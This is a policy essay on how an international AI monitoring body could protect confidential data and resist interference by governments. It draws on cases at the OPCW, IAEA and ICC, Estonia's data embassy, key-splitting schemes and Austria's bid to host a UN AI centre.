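A state chooses the grade for the information it supplies, and nobody can lower that grade without the state's written consent. If it shows an inspector something sensitive without naming a grade, the inspector must apply the highest one. The danger is that states will mark everything Highly Protected. To limit the harm, the policy lets the secretariat pass on any information that the convention requires all members to receive, whatever its grade.

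An AI body could copy most of this, but it should grade the confidentiality of collections as well as single documents, because a complete register of chip serial numbers reveals a country's capacity even though one number reveals almost nothing.

The OPCW's Director-General must investigate any state's allegation of a breach and can suspend a suspected employee in the meantime. Serving staff face discipline under the staff rules. Former staff may receive a written reprimand, a ban on working for the OPCW again, or the loss of benefits such as provident fund money. The Director-General can also waive immunity, but only if the breach was serious, the person was individually responsible for it, and it did real damage. The offender can appeal against the waiver. Even without immunity, the offender can be prosecuted only if a national law makes the leak a crime, and the OPCW policy largely leaves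 that to each state.

These penalties are probably too weak for AI. A threat to a provident fund would do little to deter an engineer who could earn millions of dollars by taking a secret to a competitor. The treaty should require every member to make such leaks a crime. It could also bar inspectors from working for an AI company for a year or two after they leave, although that would make recruitment harder. The OPCW's individual secrecy agreements last for five years after employment ends, but its general duty of silence has no time limit. Most training methods would be out of date after five years, but a whistleblower's name would still need protection.

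The nuclear rules start from the same principle. In one of its general safeguards texts, the IAEA (2026) forbids staff to disclose a commercial or industrial secret to anyone except the Director General and colleagues who need it for their duties. The Additional Protocol also requires the agency to have a "stringent regime" for secrets, covering how staff handle them, their terms of employment and the response to a breach. The governing board approves the details, and the agency publishes less about its secrecy grades and penalties than the OPCW does. Scher and colleagues write that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks. Those penalties would depend on a waiver of immunity and a national law, as at the OPCW.

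Iran says the IAEA's rules have failed. In a letter the IAEA circulated in 2021, Iran complained of two decades of leaks and unauthorised access to confidential information. IRNA, the Iranian state news agency, went further in *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), saying that leaked information helped saboteurs attack Iranian sites. Iran had an interest in blaming the IAEA, and neither text shows that its staff leaked anything. The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran go to all the governments on its board and often reach journalists within hours, so there are many possible sources.

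An AI body that circulated its reports as widely would face the same accusation and be no better able to disprove it. It could at least word each government's copy slightly differently, so that it could trace a published passage to a particular copy.

### The prosecutor's email account

An organisation with sound rules and loyal staff can still depend on a company that answers to a foreign government. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, learned this in 2025. The court's seat is in The Hague, and its agreement with the Netherlands protects its archives and communications, but its office software came from Microsoft, a US company.

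In February 2025 the US president imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Three months later, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). The information came from court staff, and Microsoft did not respond to the agency's request for comment.

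Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later disputed the story, saying the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that the company was in touch with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* gives another version, attributed to Microsoft via the magazine DataNews, in which the court itself moved Khan's email to Proton.

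These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Microsoft could have kept serving the court while one person under sanctions lost an account. It is still unclear who disconnected the account and whether the company insisted on it. But the prosecutor of an international court had to change email provider soon after a foreign president signed an order. The pressure came through a supplier in another country, and no Dutch official had broken a promise.

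The court then decided to replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, a package that includes word processing and email, as Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office 'to remain autonomous'* (2025) reported in October. The court confirmed the plan, according to Digital Watch's *ICC to replace Microsoft Office with European open-source platform*. The court will still depend on an outside supplier, ZenDiS, which belongs to the German state. But openDesk is open source, so anyone may read, copy and run its code, and the court could keep using it after a dispute with the supplier.

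An AI monitoring body would find it harder to free itself from foreign suppliers. It can replace a word processor, but most of the best chips for testing models come from Nvidia, which must obey American export law. The body might also want AI to read its files. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) mentions an underexplored option in which an AI system would go through the secret records and report only whether they show a violation. If the body rented a commercial model for this, it might be sending one company's secrets to a competitor's computers. It would do better to run a model on its own machines, after the United States and China had both had a chance to examine the model.

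### A server room in Luxembourg

Estonia has tried another way of protecting data abroad, called a data embassy. This is a group of servers in a friendly country, with protection much like an embassy's. Estonia's government runs largely on computers, and it wanted copies of its most important databases somewhere an attack on Estonia could not reach. According to GovInsider, it planned to store copies of ten databases at a secret location in Luxembourg, including those for the treasury, pensions and identity documents.

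Estonia and Luxembourg signed a treaty because they doubted that the existing rules on embassies would cover servers. Laura Kask, an Estonian official, said in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that her country did not want to be the first to find out in court. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put the treaty before Luxembourg's parliament, contains the text. Luxembourg provides the server room and Estonia pays rent. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency, and they must guard the room as well as they guard their own state's data. The stored data count as Estonia's archives, and Estonia's equipment and software licences are immune from legal process.

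According to Luxembourg's explanatory notes, Estonia's data centre in Luxembourg is not an embassy and the Vienna Convention does not apply to it. The treaty does not go as far as Estonia's chief information officer did in telling Euronews (2019) that the room was "our territory, our jurisdiction". The treaty also gives no immunity to people, so a technician who repairs the servers has no special protection from arrest.

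The agreement's termination clause may be the most useful one for an AI body. Either government can terminate the agreement with 24 months' notice, after which Luxembourg may hand the data only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can identify that person, perhaps because another country has occupied Estonia, Luxembourg must protect the data like its own archives until a lawful representative appears. A monitoring body could collapse in a dispute among its members, so its founders should decide in advance who would then get its data.

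Monaco opened a data embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. According to Luxembourg's notes on the Estonian agreement, the country already hosted data centres for international organisations, so a request from an AI body would not be unusual. A copy there would also give the body access to its records if its main host turned hostile. But each extra copy is another target for thieves. The body would probably want a second copy of its registers and inspection reports, which would be hard to reconstruct. It would have little reason to back up a company's model, because the company still has the original.

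A data embassy would not have helped with the ICC's email, and it would not stop a spying attempt like the one against the OPCW in 2018.

### Keeping less at headquarters

One way to prevent leaks is to keep sensitive material at the inspected site. The OPCW annex allows inspectors to keep photographs, plans and other sensitive papers "under lock and key" at the plant they concern. Scher and colleagues provide for something similar by letting the body's staff review training code and data on site. In a data centre, the material could sit on a disconnected computer in a locked room, with one key for the operator and another for the body. This would stop the operator from secretly editing the files and the inspectors from taking them away.

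The weakness of this method is that the evidence is on the inspected state's own territory. That state could expel the inspectors, as Iran in effect did, or claim that a fire had destroyed the room.

Digital fingerprints can reveal tampering. A program called a hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common standard, the fingerprint is always 32 bytes long, even for a two-terabyte model. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from the fingerprint or to build another file that matches it. When a company declared a training log, the body would store only the fingerprint. A year later, an inspector could run the same program on the log in the locked room and compare the results. A match would show that the log had not changed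 since the declaration, but not that it was accurate to begin with.

Fingerprints protect short or predictable information poorly. If a thief had the fingerprint of a ten-digit serial number, one good graphics card could try all ten billion possibilities within seconds. The usual remedy is to add a long, secret random number before making the fingerprint. But if every site used a different random number, the body could not tell when two sites had declared the same chip. The register would therefore probably have to contain real serial numbers and need stronger protection than the logs.

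Other methods would let the body check a claim without seeing the data. In confidential computing, a processor runs an agreed program in a sealed area that even the machine's operator cannot read, and issues a signed statement of what it ran. The program could examine a training log and release only whether the run had stayed below the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this approach may suit such agreements well. But the parties would have to trust the processor's maker, and China might not trust an American one. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, would avoid that problem. In early 2025, however, such proofs still needed enormous amounts of extra computing, and the ones Baker and colleagues considered did not hide a model's design.

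### A key in five parts

The body would still have to keep some files at headquarters, and it would encrypt them. Anyone holding the key could read them all, so the founders might prefer to divide it, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a hypothetical arrangement not taken from any draft treaty, the United States, China, the host, the secretariat and a fifth state, such as Brazil, would each hold one share of the key. Any three shares would be enough to decrypt the files, while two would reveal nothing.

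Suppose the key is the number 20. A computer picks two more numbers at random, say 7 and 3, and uses them to write the formula for a curve, 20 + 7x + 3x². It gives each holder one point on the curve. For x = 1 to 5, the values are 30 for the United States, 46 for China, 68 for the host, 96 for the secretariat and 130 for Brazil. The computer then deletes the formula.

Only one curve of this type passes through any three of the points, so three holders can work out its height at zero, which is the key. For the United States, China and the host, the calculation is 3 × 30 − 3 × 46 + 68 = 20. Two holders cannot recover the key, because curves through their two points can cross zero at any height. Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that removes even small clues about the key.

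Any three of the five holders could open the archive, so blocking an opening would take three refusals. Of the ten possible groups of three, three include both the United States and China, six include one of them, and one includes neither. The United States and China could therefore not keep the archive closed by themselves, and the host, the secretariat and Brazil could together open it over both countries' objections.

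| Situation | Who can open the archive | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| All five take part | Any three | Any three |
| Two leave and destroy their shares | The remaining three together | Any one of the three |
| Two leave and keep their shares | The remaining three together, or the two leavers with one partner | Any one of the three can stop the other two, but not leavers who have found a partner |

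The third case is the worrying one. If the United States and China both walked out with their shares and a copy of the encrypted files, they would need to persuade or pressure only one other holder. The host would also need only one ally if it seized the secretariat's share, which would normally be in a building on its territory, because it would then have two shares. The secretariat should therefore keep its share in another country, perhaps in a data embassy.

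Washington and Beijing would probably reject a system in which three others could overrule them. The founders could satisfy them by adding two more layers of encryption and giving each government one of the keys, so that both would have to agree before any file could be opened. But either government could then block access to evidence of its own cheating. Dividing the key would also conflict with the draft by Scher and colleagues, under which both governments already receive all the files, so it would do little to protect the data from them.

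Divided keys suit files that the body rarely needs, such as whistleblowers' names, copies of models and raw logs kept in case of a dispute. They do not suit the chip register, because inspectors would consult it every day and could not assemble three key holders each time. Each file should have its own key, so that opening one does not expose the rest. The holders can also do their parts of the decryption separately, so that the complete key never exists on one computer.

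When a holder announced it was leaving, the others would have to act quickly. Three of them could open the archive, encrypt it again with a new key and issue new shares to all the remaining holders. Old copies of the archive would still open with three old shares, so everyone who stayed would have to destroy their old shares. If two holders had left, only their two old shares would then exist, one too few to open an old copy.

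## How do governments interfere with organisations despite these promises?

Governments have interfered with international organisations by denying visas to delegates, leaving judges without bank accounts and moving to dismiss directors. Dividing a key protects files, but it doesn't prevent any of this. In some cases the host government interfered, despite having promised in writing not to. In others it was a member state or a government that was neither host nor member, and the headquarters agreement was then of little use.

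### Refusing entry

The best-known disputes over entry concern the United Nations in New York. Its 1947 headquarters agreement forbids American authorities from impeding travel to headquarters by members' representatives or anyone the UN has invited on official business (section 11). The rule applies regardless of relations between the governments concerned (section 12).

The agreement has no exception for national security, but when Congress approved it, legislators added a sentence preserving the country's right to protect its security and to control the entry of foreigners anywhere except the headquarters district and its immediate surroundings. The UN does not accept that this lets the United States keep an invited person away from headquarters, and the two sides have never settled the question.

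In November 1988 Yasser Arafat, chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), applied for a US visa to address the UN General Assembly. The PLO was not a state, but it had been an observer at the Assembly since 1974. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, refused the visa, saying that Arafat knew of terrorism by PLO members and supported it. The UN's legal counsel said the United States was obliged to issue the visa, and the Assembly voted 151 to 2 to ask it to reconsider. Shultz refused, so the Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where Arafat spoke on 13 December.

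The United States did much the same in August 2025, when it refused or revoked the visas of the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and about 80 other officials shortly before the Assembly's annual meeting. The State Department cited national security and complained that the Palestinians were taking their case to international courts. It exempted the staff of the Palestinian mission in New York. This time the Assembly voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video, which he did on 25 September.

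The host was responsible in both cases. Section 21 of the agreement provides for arbitration, and since 2019 the Assembly has repeatedly urged the secretary-general to consider using it over visas, but no visa dispute is known to have reached a tribunal. Delegates have preferred to meet elsewhere or by video, which they can arrange themselves.

The same remedy helped the ICC in 2026. In September its member states moved that year's assembly from UN headquarters to The Hague because several of the court's elected officials were under American sanctions and some delegations and campaign groups faced visa restrictions, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026). The organisers insisted that the move set no precedent. They also had to compress the session from 11 days to 8 (Jimenez Martinez, *Governing Under Siege*, 2026).

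If the host state refused someone a visa, an AI monitoring body could still let them give a speech by video. Video would be much less suitable for a council meeting on secret evidence, and no use to an engineer who had to take apart a suspect measuring device in the body's laboratory. The body would need a second site where these people could work, in a country unlikely to refuse them visas too.

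### Closing an office

In December 1987 Congress passed a law that forbade the PLO to keep an office in the United States. The PLO had run an observer mission to the UN in New York since the 1970s. The State Department had already told Congress that closing the mission would break the headquarters agreement. The attorney general, Edwin Meese, nevertheless ordered the mission to close by 21 March 1988, the day the law took effect.

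The secretary-general had already asked for arbitration in January, and the United States had declined. The General Assembly then asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether the United States had to arbitrate, but not whether the closure was lawful. The United States argued that arbitration would be premature while the matter was before its own courts. On 26 April the judges unanimously advised that it had to arbitrate, and recalled that a state cannot use its domestic law to escape a treaty. The opinion was only advisory, and the United States still did not appoint an arbitrator.

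The Justice Department sued to enforce the closure, but in June 1988 Edmund Palmieri, a judge in Manhattan, ruled against it. He reasoned that Congress could override a treaty only if it said so clearly, and the new law didn't mention the UN mission or the headquarters agreement. The government decided not to appeal, and the mission is still there.

The international remedy produced a clear ruling but no action, and a domestic judge resolved the dispute by reading a statute narrowly. One more sentence in the statute might have changed the result. The agreement still mattered, because it gave the judge a reason to read the statute that way. No headquarters agreement covered the PLO's separate office in Washington, and the US government closed it in 2018. Founders of an AI body could look for a host whose courts put treaties above later statutes. They could also have the headquarters agreement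 explicitly cover members' permanent missions, since a government that cannot keep an office near the inspectorate will find it hard to follow the inspectors' work.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The ICC is the hardest case for a host because the government interfering with it, the United States, is neither its host nor a member. EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026) traces the US objection to the court's power over American citizens to an old principle that no state has to answer to an international tribunal it has not accepted. But the ICC can try an American for a crime committed on a member's territory. The court's defenders reply that the member could already try that person in its own courts, so members may pool that power in a joint court.

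A coalition that founded an AI monitoring body without the United States would face the same argument. If the body's inspectors examined an American company's data centre in France, they would have France's consent but not that of the United States.

The United States has sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court under an executive order of February 2025. It began with the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and added judges and deputy prosecutors in June, August and December of that year. When it listed four officials in August, it called the court a "national security threat" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A year later it listed the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer. Russia was the only other country to have sanctioned Akane, according to *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer* (Shelton, 2026).

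By October 2026 the list had grown to 17 names, according to a State Department fact sheet summarised in *October 9, 2026* (2026), a blog post by Mr. Sanctions. Some of them worked outside the court. In 2025 the United States also listed a UN human rights expert, Francesca Albanese, and three Palestinian groups that had helped the prosecutor. Outside experts and whistleblowers who helped an AI body could also be sanctioned.

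#### What a listing does

A US sanctions listing bars a person from the country, freezes any property they have there, and forbids anyone under American jurisdiction to deal with them or provide them services, as the Asser Institute's *What US sanctions against the ICC mean for international justice* (2026) explains. Immunity is no defence when a company closes a listed person's account, because nobody has sued, arrested or searched that person.

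US sanctions on International Criminal Court officials also affect their lives in Europe. Khan lost access to a Microsoft email account (the company disputes its part in this) and banks froze his money, according to ABC News' *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). Nicolas Guillou, a French judge sanctioned in August 2025, told Le Monde that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France within hours. European banks have often gone further than American law requires, because a bank that needs access to dollars would rather lose one customer than risk a US penalty.

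On 9 October 2026 the US Treasury put the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself on its sanctions list. *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) quotes the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, as saying that "either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC". The same day the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, issued four general licences (*International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses*, 2026). One permits certain transactions with the court, and the other three cover telecommunications and business software, pensions, and some detainees.

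The first licence runs for 180 days, until 7 April 2027. The State Department said this period was meant to give the court's members time to make "meaningful progress" on American concerns, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). The listing is already in force, but the licences hold back much of its effect, and Washington can use the deadline to bargain.

James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher in The Hague, doubts that the licences give the court much relief. In the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), Sexton points out that the United States can withdraw them at any time and that companies around the world will already be looking for a way out of working with the court. A court official had recently said that over 90 per cent of the court's work at the start of 2025 relied directly or indirectly on American companies.

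#### What the Netherlands and the European Union did

The Dutch government has kept the promises in its own agreement with the court, and has tried to limit the damage from the United States, which made the court no such promises. ABC News reported that, before the October listing, the government was already looking for ways to keep paying staff and protected witnesses and to keep the detention centre secure. The court had meanwhile moved away from Microsoft and switched to insurers and other financial firms with no business in the United States. Two people familiar with the talks said that American officials had also encouraged the Netherlands to leave the court, even though it is the host.

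After the listing, the prime minister, Rob Jetten, condemned it and promised to defend the court "brick by brick", according to Darroch (2026), in *Jetten condemns planned US sanctions against ICC, urges dialogue*. News Made Clear's *Dutch government seeks clarity on ICC payments within weeks* (2026), an AI-written summary of Dutch news agency reports, reports that the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, was discussing a solution to payment difficulties with the Dutch central bank and the European Commission, and called finding one challenging. The same summary reports that the Commission urged European suppliers on 23 October to keep serving the court.

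The European Union has a stronger instrument, its 1996 blocking statute, which it has been reluctant to use. The statute is a regulation that forbids European companies to comply with foreign sanctions that the Commission has listed. Members of the Dutch parliament wanted to protect the court but disagreed about whether to use the statute immediately, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament united on protecting ICC against US sanctions* (2026). In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) argues that the Commission should activate the statute before the American licence expires.

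Sexton doubts that the statute would work, because a bank that had to choose between a European fine and losing access to the American financial system would probably pay the fine. It is also unclear whether the statute could shield the court itself, which is an international body and not a European one. These doubts fit what happened in 2018, when the EU activated the statute to protect trade with Iran from American sanctions and the French oil company Total left Iran within weeks anyway. The statute might still help with smaller suppliers that do no business in America and only need a legal reason to stay.

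#### The position in December 2026

Attempts to undo the sanctions in American courts have had mixed results. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from penalising two American human rights advocates for helping the prosecutor, because the executive order probably violated their freedom of speech. That reasoning offers little protection to a foreign judge in The Hague. Three ICC judges are suing to overturn their listings and the order itself, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. An earlier round of sanctions, imposed on Khan's predecessor and a colleague in 2020, ended only after Americans elected a different president.

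The court's 125 members met in The Hague from 30 November. Van den Berg (2026), in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, reported that they were expected to agree on who might lead talks with Washington but not on what to offer. The members played down the sanctions in public, but several diplomats said privately that they could clarify whether the court may prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states. On 3 December Berendsen told the meeting that the Netherlands aimed to reverse the sanctions, prevent new ones and protect the court's independence, according to Darroch (2026), in *Berendsen says Netherlands will fight US sanctions against ICC*.

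The critics quoted there think the Dutch have been too soft. The Rights Forum, a Dutch campaign group, says the Dutch government's talks with Washington would weaken the court's powers. Its evidence comes from unnamed diplomats, so it is hard to judge, but the proposals under discussion closely match American demands. One would give heads of state and government immunity, and another would exempt citizens of non-member states from the court's jurisdiction. If the court's members adopted them in exchange for a new licence, the sanctions would have changed its mandate without any American official entering its premises.

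The United States has also lobbied members individually. Chad's foreign minister said an American official had asked the country in July to reconsider its membership, and Chad then announced it would leave.

An AI monitoring body would be at least as vulnerable as the court. It would need American chips for its test cluster, software updates for those chips, and banks willing to pay inspectors in dozens of countries. A treaty could forbid members to sanction the body or anyone who works for it, but this would bind the United States only while it was a member. If the United States never joined, or withdrew after an unwelcome finding, the body would be as exposed to American sanctions as the court is now. The host could do little more than help it find a local bank and European suppliers.

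### Spying on the building and on the line

On 10 April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, landed in Amsterdam with diplomatic passports. They hired a car and parked it at the hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. An antenna for breaking into the headquarters' wireless network was in the boot, under a coat. The OPCW had just analysed the nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury, and was about to investigate a suspected chemical attack in Syria.

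Dutch military intelligence, with British help, caught the team on 13 April, took its equipment and put all four men on a plane to Moscow the same day. In October the defence minister published their names, photographs and passports, as well as a taxi receipt for a ride from a GRU barracks to the airport. The United States then charged seven GRU officers, and in 2020 the EU imposed sanctions on the four men, but nobody has stood trial. Russia called the visit a routine trip.

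Russia, the state responsible, was a member of the OPCW. It had accepted in the Chemical Weapons Convention that the organisation should have the privileges and immunities it needs to work, and trying to break into its network is hard to reconcile with that. The Netherlands had to exercise due diligence in protecting the OPCW's premises, and it clearly did. Prosecuting the intruders might have deterred others more than expelling them did, but the swift response kept the intruders out, and the GRU lost much of its secrecy through the publicity.

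Dutch agencies stopped another attempt in April 2022. Sergey Cherkasov, a GRU officer, had spent years building a false Brazilian identity and had won an internship at the ICC, to which Russia does not belong. The Dutch security service identified him as a spy, and immigration officers refused him entry at the airport. An AI body might object to its host vetting recruits, but vetting is meant to catch infiltrators like Cherkasov.

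A host state can do much less to protect an organisation from remote spying. In September 2023 the ICC found an intruder in its computer systems, and it later said that the purpose was espionage, without naming a country. In December 2004 The Washington Post reported that the American government had dozens of intercepted telephone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats. Unnamed officials said the government was searching the calls for a reason to remove him. An IAEA spokesman said the agency had always assumed that this sort of thing happened. There was no complaint to a tribunal and no penalty. The United States was a member of the IAEA, but the host was Austria, which could not have enforced its ban on interception against the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service.

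Host states sometimes spy on the organisations they host. In early 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at a British intelligence agency, leaked an NSA memo asking for British help in spying on Security Council delegations before the vote on war with Iraq. Ten years later Der Spiegel, using documents from Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had broken the encryption of the UN's video conferences in the summer of 2012. The United States has been bound since 1970 by the UN's general treaty on immunities, which makes the organisation's archives inviolable. After protests, it assured the UN that it was not monitoring the organisation's communications and would not do so in future, but it gave no assurance about the past.

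The host's domestic law also makes some difference, since a prosecutor needs a crime to charge, and Austrian law has traditionally punished only spying directed against Austria. But even a strict law is mostly useful against people the police can reach. A host that is good at catching foreign spies also has the skill to spy on the organisation it hosts, which has few ways to tell whether this is happening. An AI body would have to accept some of that risk, because without a capable local counter-intelligence service it would be relying on its own guards to detect foreign spies.

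### Removing a director

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the OPCW in 1997. The members re-elected him unanimously in 2000, a year before his first term ended. Less than two years later, the United States wanted him removed.

American officials accused Bustani of financial mismanagement, demoralising the staff and rash initiatives. Bustani has always said the real reason was the OPCW's effort to persuade Iraq to join the convention, which would have brought inspectors into the country while Washington was making its case for war. Bustani also says that John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, came to The Hague and demanded his resignation within 24 hours. Bolton maintains that the problem was incompetence. The organisation did have money troubles, so the official complaint had some basis, but the timing makes Bustani's account plausible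 too.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no procedure for dismissing a director-general, but it obliges each member to respect the international character of the job and not to try to influence whoever holds it. In March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council for a vote of no confidence in the director-general, José Bustani, and lost. It then called a special session of all the members, which voted on 22 April to end Bustani's term at once, with 48 votes in favour, 7 against and 43 abstentions. The United States paid 22 per cent of the budget, and many delegates feared what would happen if it stopped paying.

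Bustani took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, the staff court discussed earlier. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not review a political decision by its members. The judges rejected this argument and set the dismissal aside in July 2003, holding that an organisation cannot work properly if its members can remove an independent official whenever they lose confidence in that person. Bustani had not asked to be reinstated, and the tribunal awarded him his salary for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages. By then, American troops were in Baghdad and Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had been running the OPCW for a year.

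The judgment gave a later director only a little protection, because the organisation itself pays the compensation a year afterwards and the government behind the dismissal loses very little. Support from member states matters more. ElBaradei kept his post despite the search through the intercepted calls because the United States could not find enough other governments to oppose a third term, and in June 2005 it gave up and joined the consensus.

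The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give a director-general less formal protection than Bustani had, since the council could recall the holder at any time. In practice the post might be more secure, because the council decides by consensus and so presumably neither the United States nor China could dismiss a director-general alone. But one who displeased both, for instance by finding that both had cheated, would have no defence. The founders could require the council to state specific grounds and let a tribunal suspend the dismissal until it had ruled, which would protect independence more than compensating a dismissed director-general would.

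### What a good host can prevent

| Interference | Responsible in these cases | What a well-behaved host can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing visas to people invited to headquarters | Host | Prevent it by issuing them |
| Closing a mission | Host | Prevent it |
| Spying from nearby or through recruits | Member, outsider | Often stop it, with a good security service |
| Intercepting communications from afar | Host, member, unknown | Abstain from it, and warn and advise the organisation |
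| Sanctions on staff or the organisation | Outsider | Soften them with payment routes and new suppliers |
| Dismissing the director | Members | Nothing as host |

Choosing the right host solves most of the problem with visas and missions, provided that the host keeps cooperating. But other states may put pressure on the host to stop. The United States pressed the Netherlands over the ICC, and a smaller or poorer host might have given in. A government that depends on a great power for its defence or exports can keep every clause of its headquarters agreement and still find reasons to delay the visa of an inspector whom that power dislikes.

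The effect of sanctions depends mainly on who controls the banks, chips and software the organisation uses. Moving the ICC from The Hague to Geneva or Vienna would not have saved Guillou's hotel booking, because Expedia would still have been an American company. Whether a dismissal succeeds depends on the treaty's rules and how many members are willing to resist, not on the city where they vote.

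## How do Vienna, Geneva and The Hague compare as hosts?

Vienna, Geneva and The Hague all host organisations that rival powers use, and any of them could probably host an AI monitoring body. Austria has already asked for an AI institution of its own, but the centre it describes would be much less intrusive than an inspectorate.

### Austria's bid for a UN centre

News.at's *UNO-KI-Zentrum in Wien* (2026) describes an Austrian plan for an international centre in Vienna, anchored in the United Nations, that could pool expertise for evaluating AI models, developing standards and building confidence between states. The government of Chancellor Christian Stocker argues that Vienna is the only one of the UN's four headquarters cities in the European Union, the others being New York, Geneva and Nairobi. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary in charge of AI policy, presented the plan on 27 October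 2026 at the virtual leaders' meeting that Finland and Norway hosted. The meeting was a good place to look for partners because the two countries' call for control of frontier models had by then grown from 22 signatories to 33 leaders from 31 countries.

The government names two organisations in Vienna as models. The IAEA sends inspectors to check nuclear material, while the preparatory commission for the nuclear-test-ban treaty, known as the CTBTO, relies mostly on remote sensors. Its network, planned at 337 stations and laboratories around the world, detects tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles, and a data centre in Vienna passes the readings to member states. The treaty has never entered into force, so the commission cannot yet carry out the on-site inspections it provides for, but the commission has built and run the monitoring system anyway. A similar commission for AI could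 collect readings from power meters and cameras in data centres while the great powers debated ratification, provided that the states concerned let it install the equipment.

The tasks Austria has proposed don't go that far. They include evaluating models, which is work for a testing laboratory, but not chip registers or inspections. If the centre were part of the UN itself, though, the UN's general treaty on immunities, which both the United States and China have accepted, would protect its staff and archives from the first day. The IAEA and the test-ban commission lacked that protection at the start because they are separate organisations and needed agreements of their own. As part of the UN, the centre would also be subject to the UN's budget, its hiring rules and the politics of the General Assembly.

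Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, met Stocker and Pröll on 28 October at a conference in Vienna and welcomed the plan. He said that AI was developing faster than our ability to control it and that no single state or company could manage the risks. That is a reason for international cooperation, but not for choosing Vienna over Geneva. According to News.at, they also discussed attracting AI talent to Austria, which suggests that the government sees some economic benefit in the centre too.

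The opposition Greens liked the idea of Vienna but thought the government should first meet its existing obligations on AI oversight. Grüne (2026) pointed out that the EU's AI Act required every member state to set up supervisory authorities for AI by 2 August 2025, and that Austria still had none more than a year later. Their digital spokesperson, Süleyman Zorba, added that federal offices were introducing AI tools that no independent body checked. The missed deadline is easy to verify, even if an opposition party has its own reasons to complain. The lack of an authority would matter to a monitoring body, which would look there for local officials who know how to read a company's records.

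Pröll returned to the plan on 19 November, in a speech on AI policy at the National Library in Vienna. According to a government press release, international experts at the centre would examine what powerful AI systems can do, possibly with a focus on AI for peace and development (APA-OTS, *KIPPPUNKT*, 2026). Pröll also said the centre was "explicitly" not about new bans or additional regulation. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July, he had called for a binding international framework (APA-OTS, *Pröll setzt sich in Genf für globale KI-Regeln ein*, 2026). The two positions are compatible, since one institution can study AI while another makes rules for it. But the softer wording in November was probably meant to keep reluctant governments interested, and Austria is not currently offering to host a body that could order a company to stop.

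The UN has made no decision, there is no budget or timetable, and Austria still has to settle the centre's tasks, funding and link to the UN with its partners. Pröll calls the centre a first building block of the national AI strategy, which is due in the first half of 2027. Officials will start evaluating public comments on the strategy in the spring, according to News.at's *Pröll will Umgang mit KI in die Verfassung schreiben* (2026). Austria will also sit on the UN Security Council in 2027 and 2028, as Vindobona's *Austrian Foreign Minister Meinl-Reisinger on a Diplomatic Tour* (2026) notes. That will give its diplomats two years of regular contact with their American and Chinese counterparts, but no special power over where the UN locates its bodies.

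### Neutrality in law and in practice

In October 1955, a few months after the four occupying powers had agreed to leave, Austria's parliament passed a constitutional law declaring the country permanently neutral and promising never to join a military alliance or allow foreign military bases on its territory. The Soviet Union had made neutrality a condition for withdrawing its troops, but the law is domestic, and a two-thirds majority in parliament could change it.

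When Austria joined the European Union in 1995, it amended its constitution so that it could take part in the common foreign policy, including economic sanctions. The EU treaty's mutual defence clause respects the special position of neutral members. Austrian neutrality is therefore now mainly military. In 2022, when the EU began paying for weapons for Ukraine, Austria abstained without blocking the others.

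The European powers recognised Swiss neutrality in 1815. The Swiss constitution requires the government and parliament to safeguard it but doesn't define it. The firm obligations come from the Hague Conventions of 1907, which forbid a neutral state to provide either side in a war with troops, arms from its own stocks or the use of its territory. The rest is policy, which the Federal Council can adjust to circumstances. Switzerland stayed out of the UN until 2002 for fear of compromising its neutrality, but served on the Security Council in 2023 and 2024.

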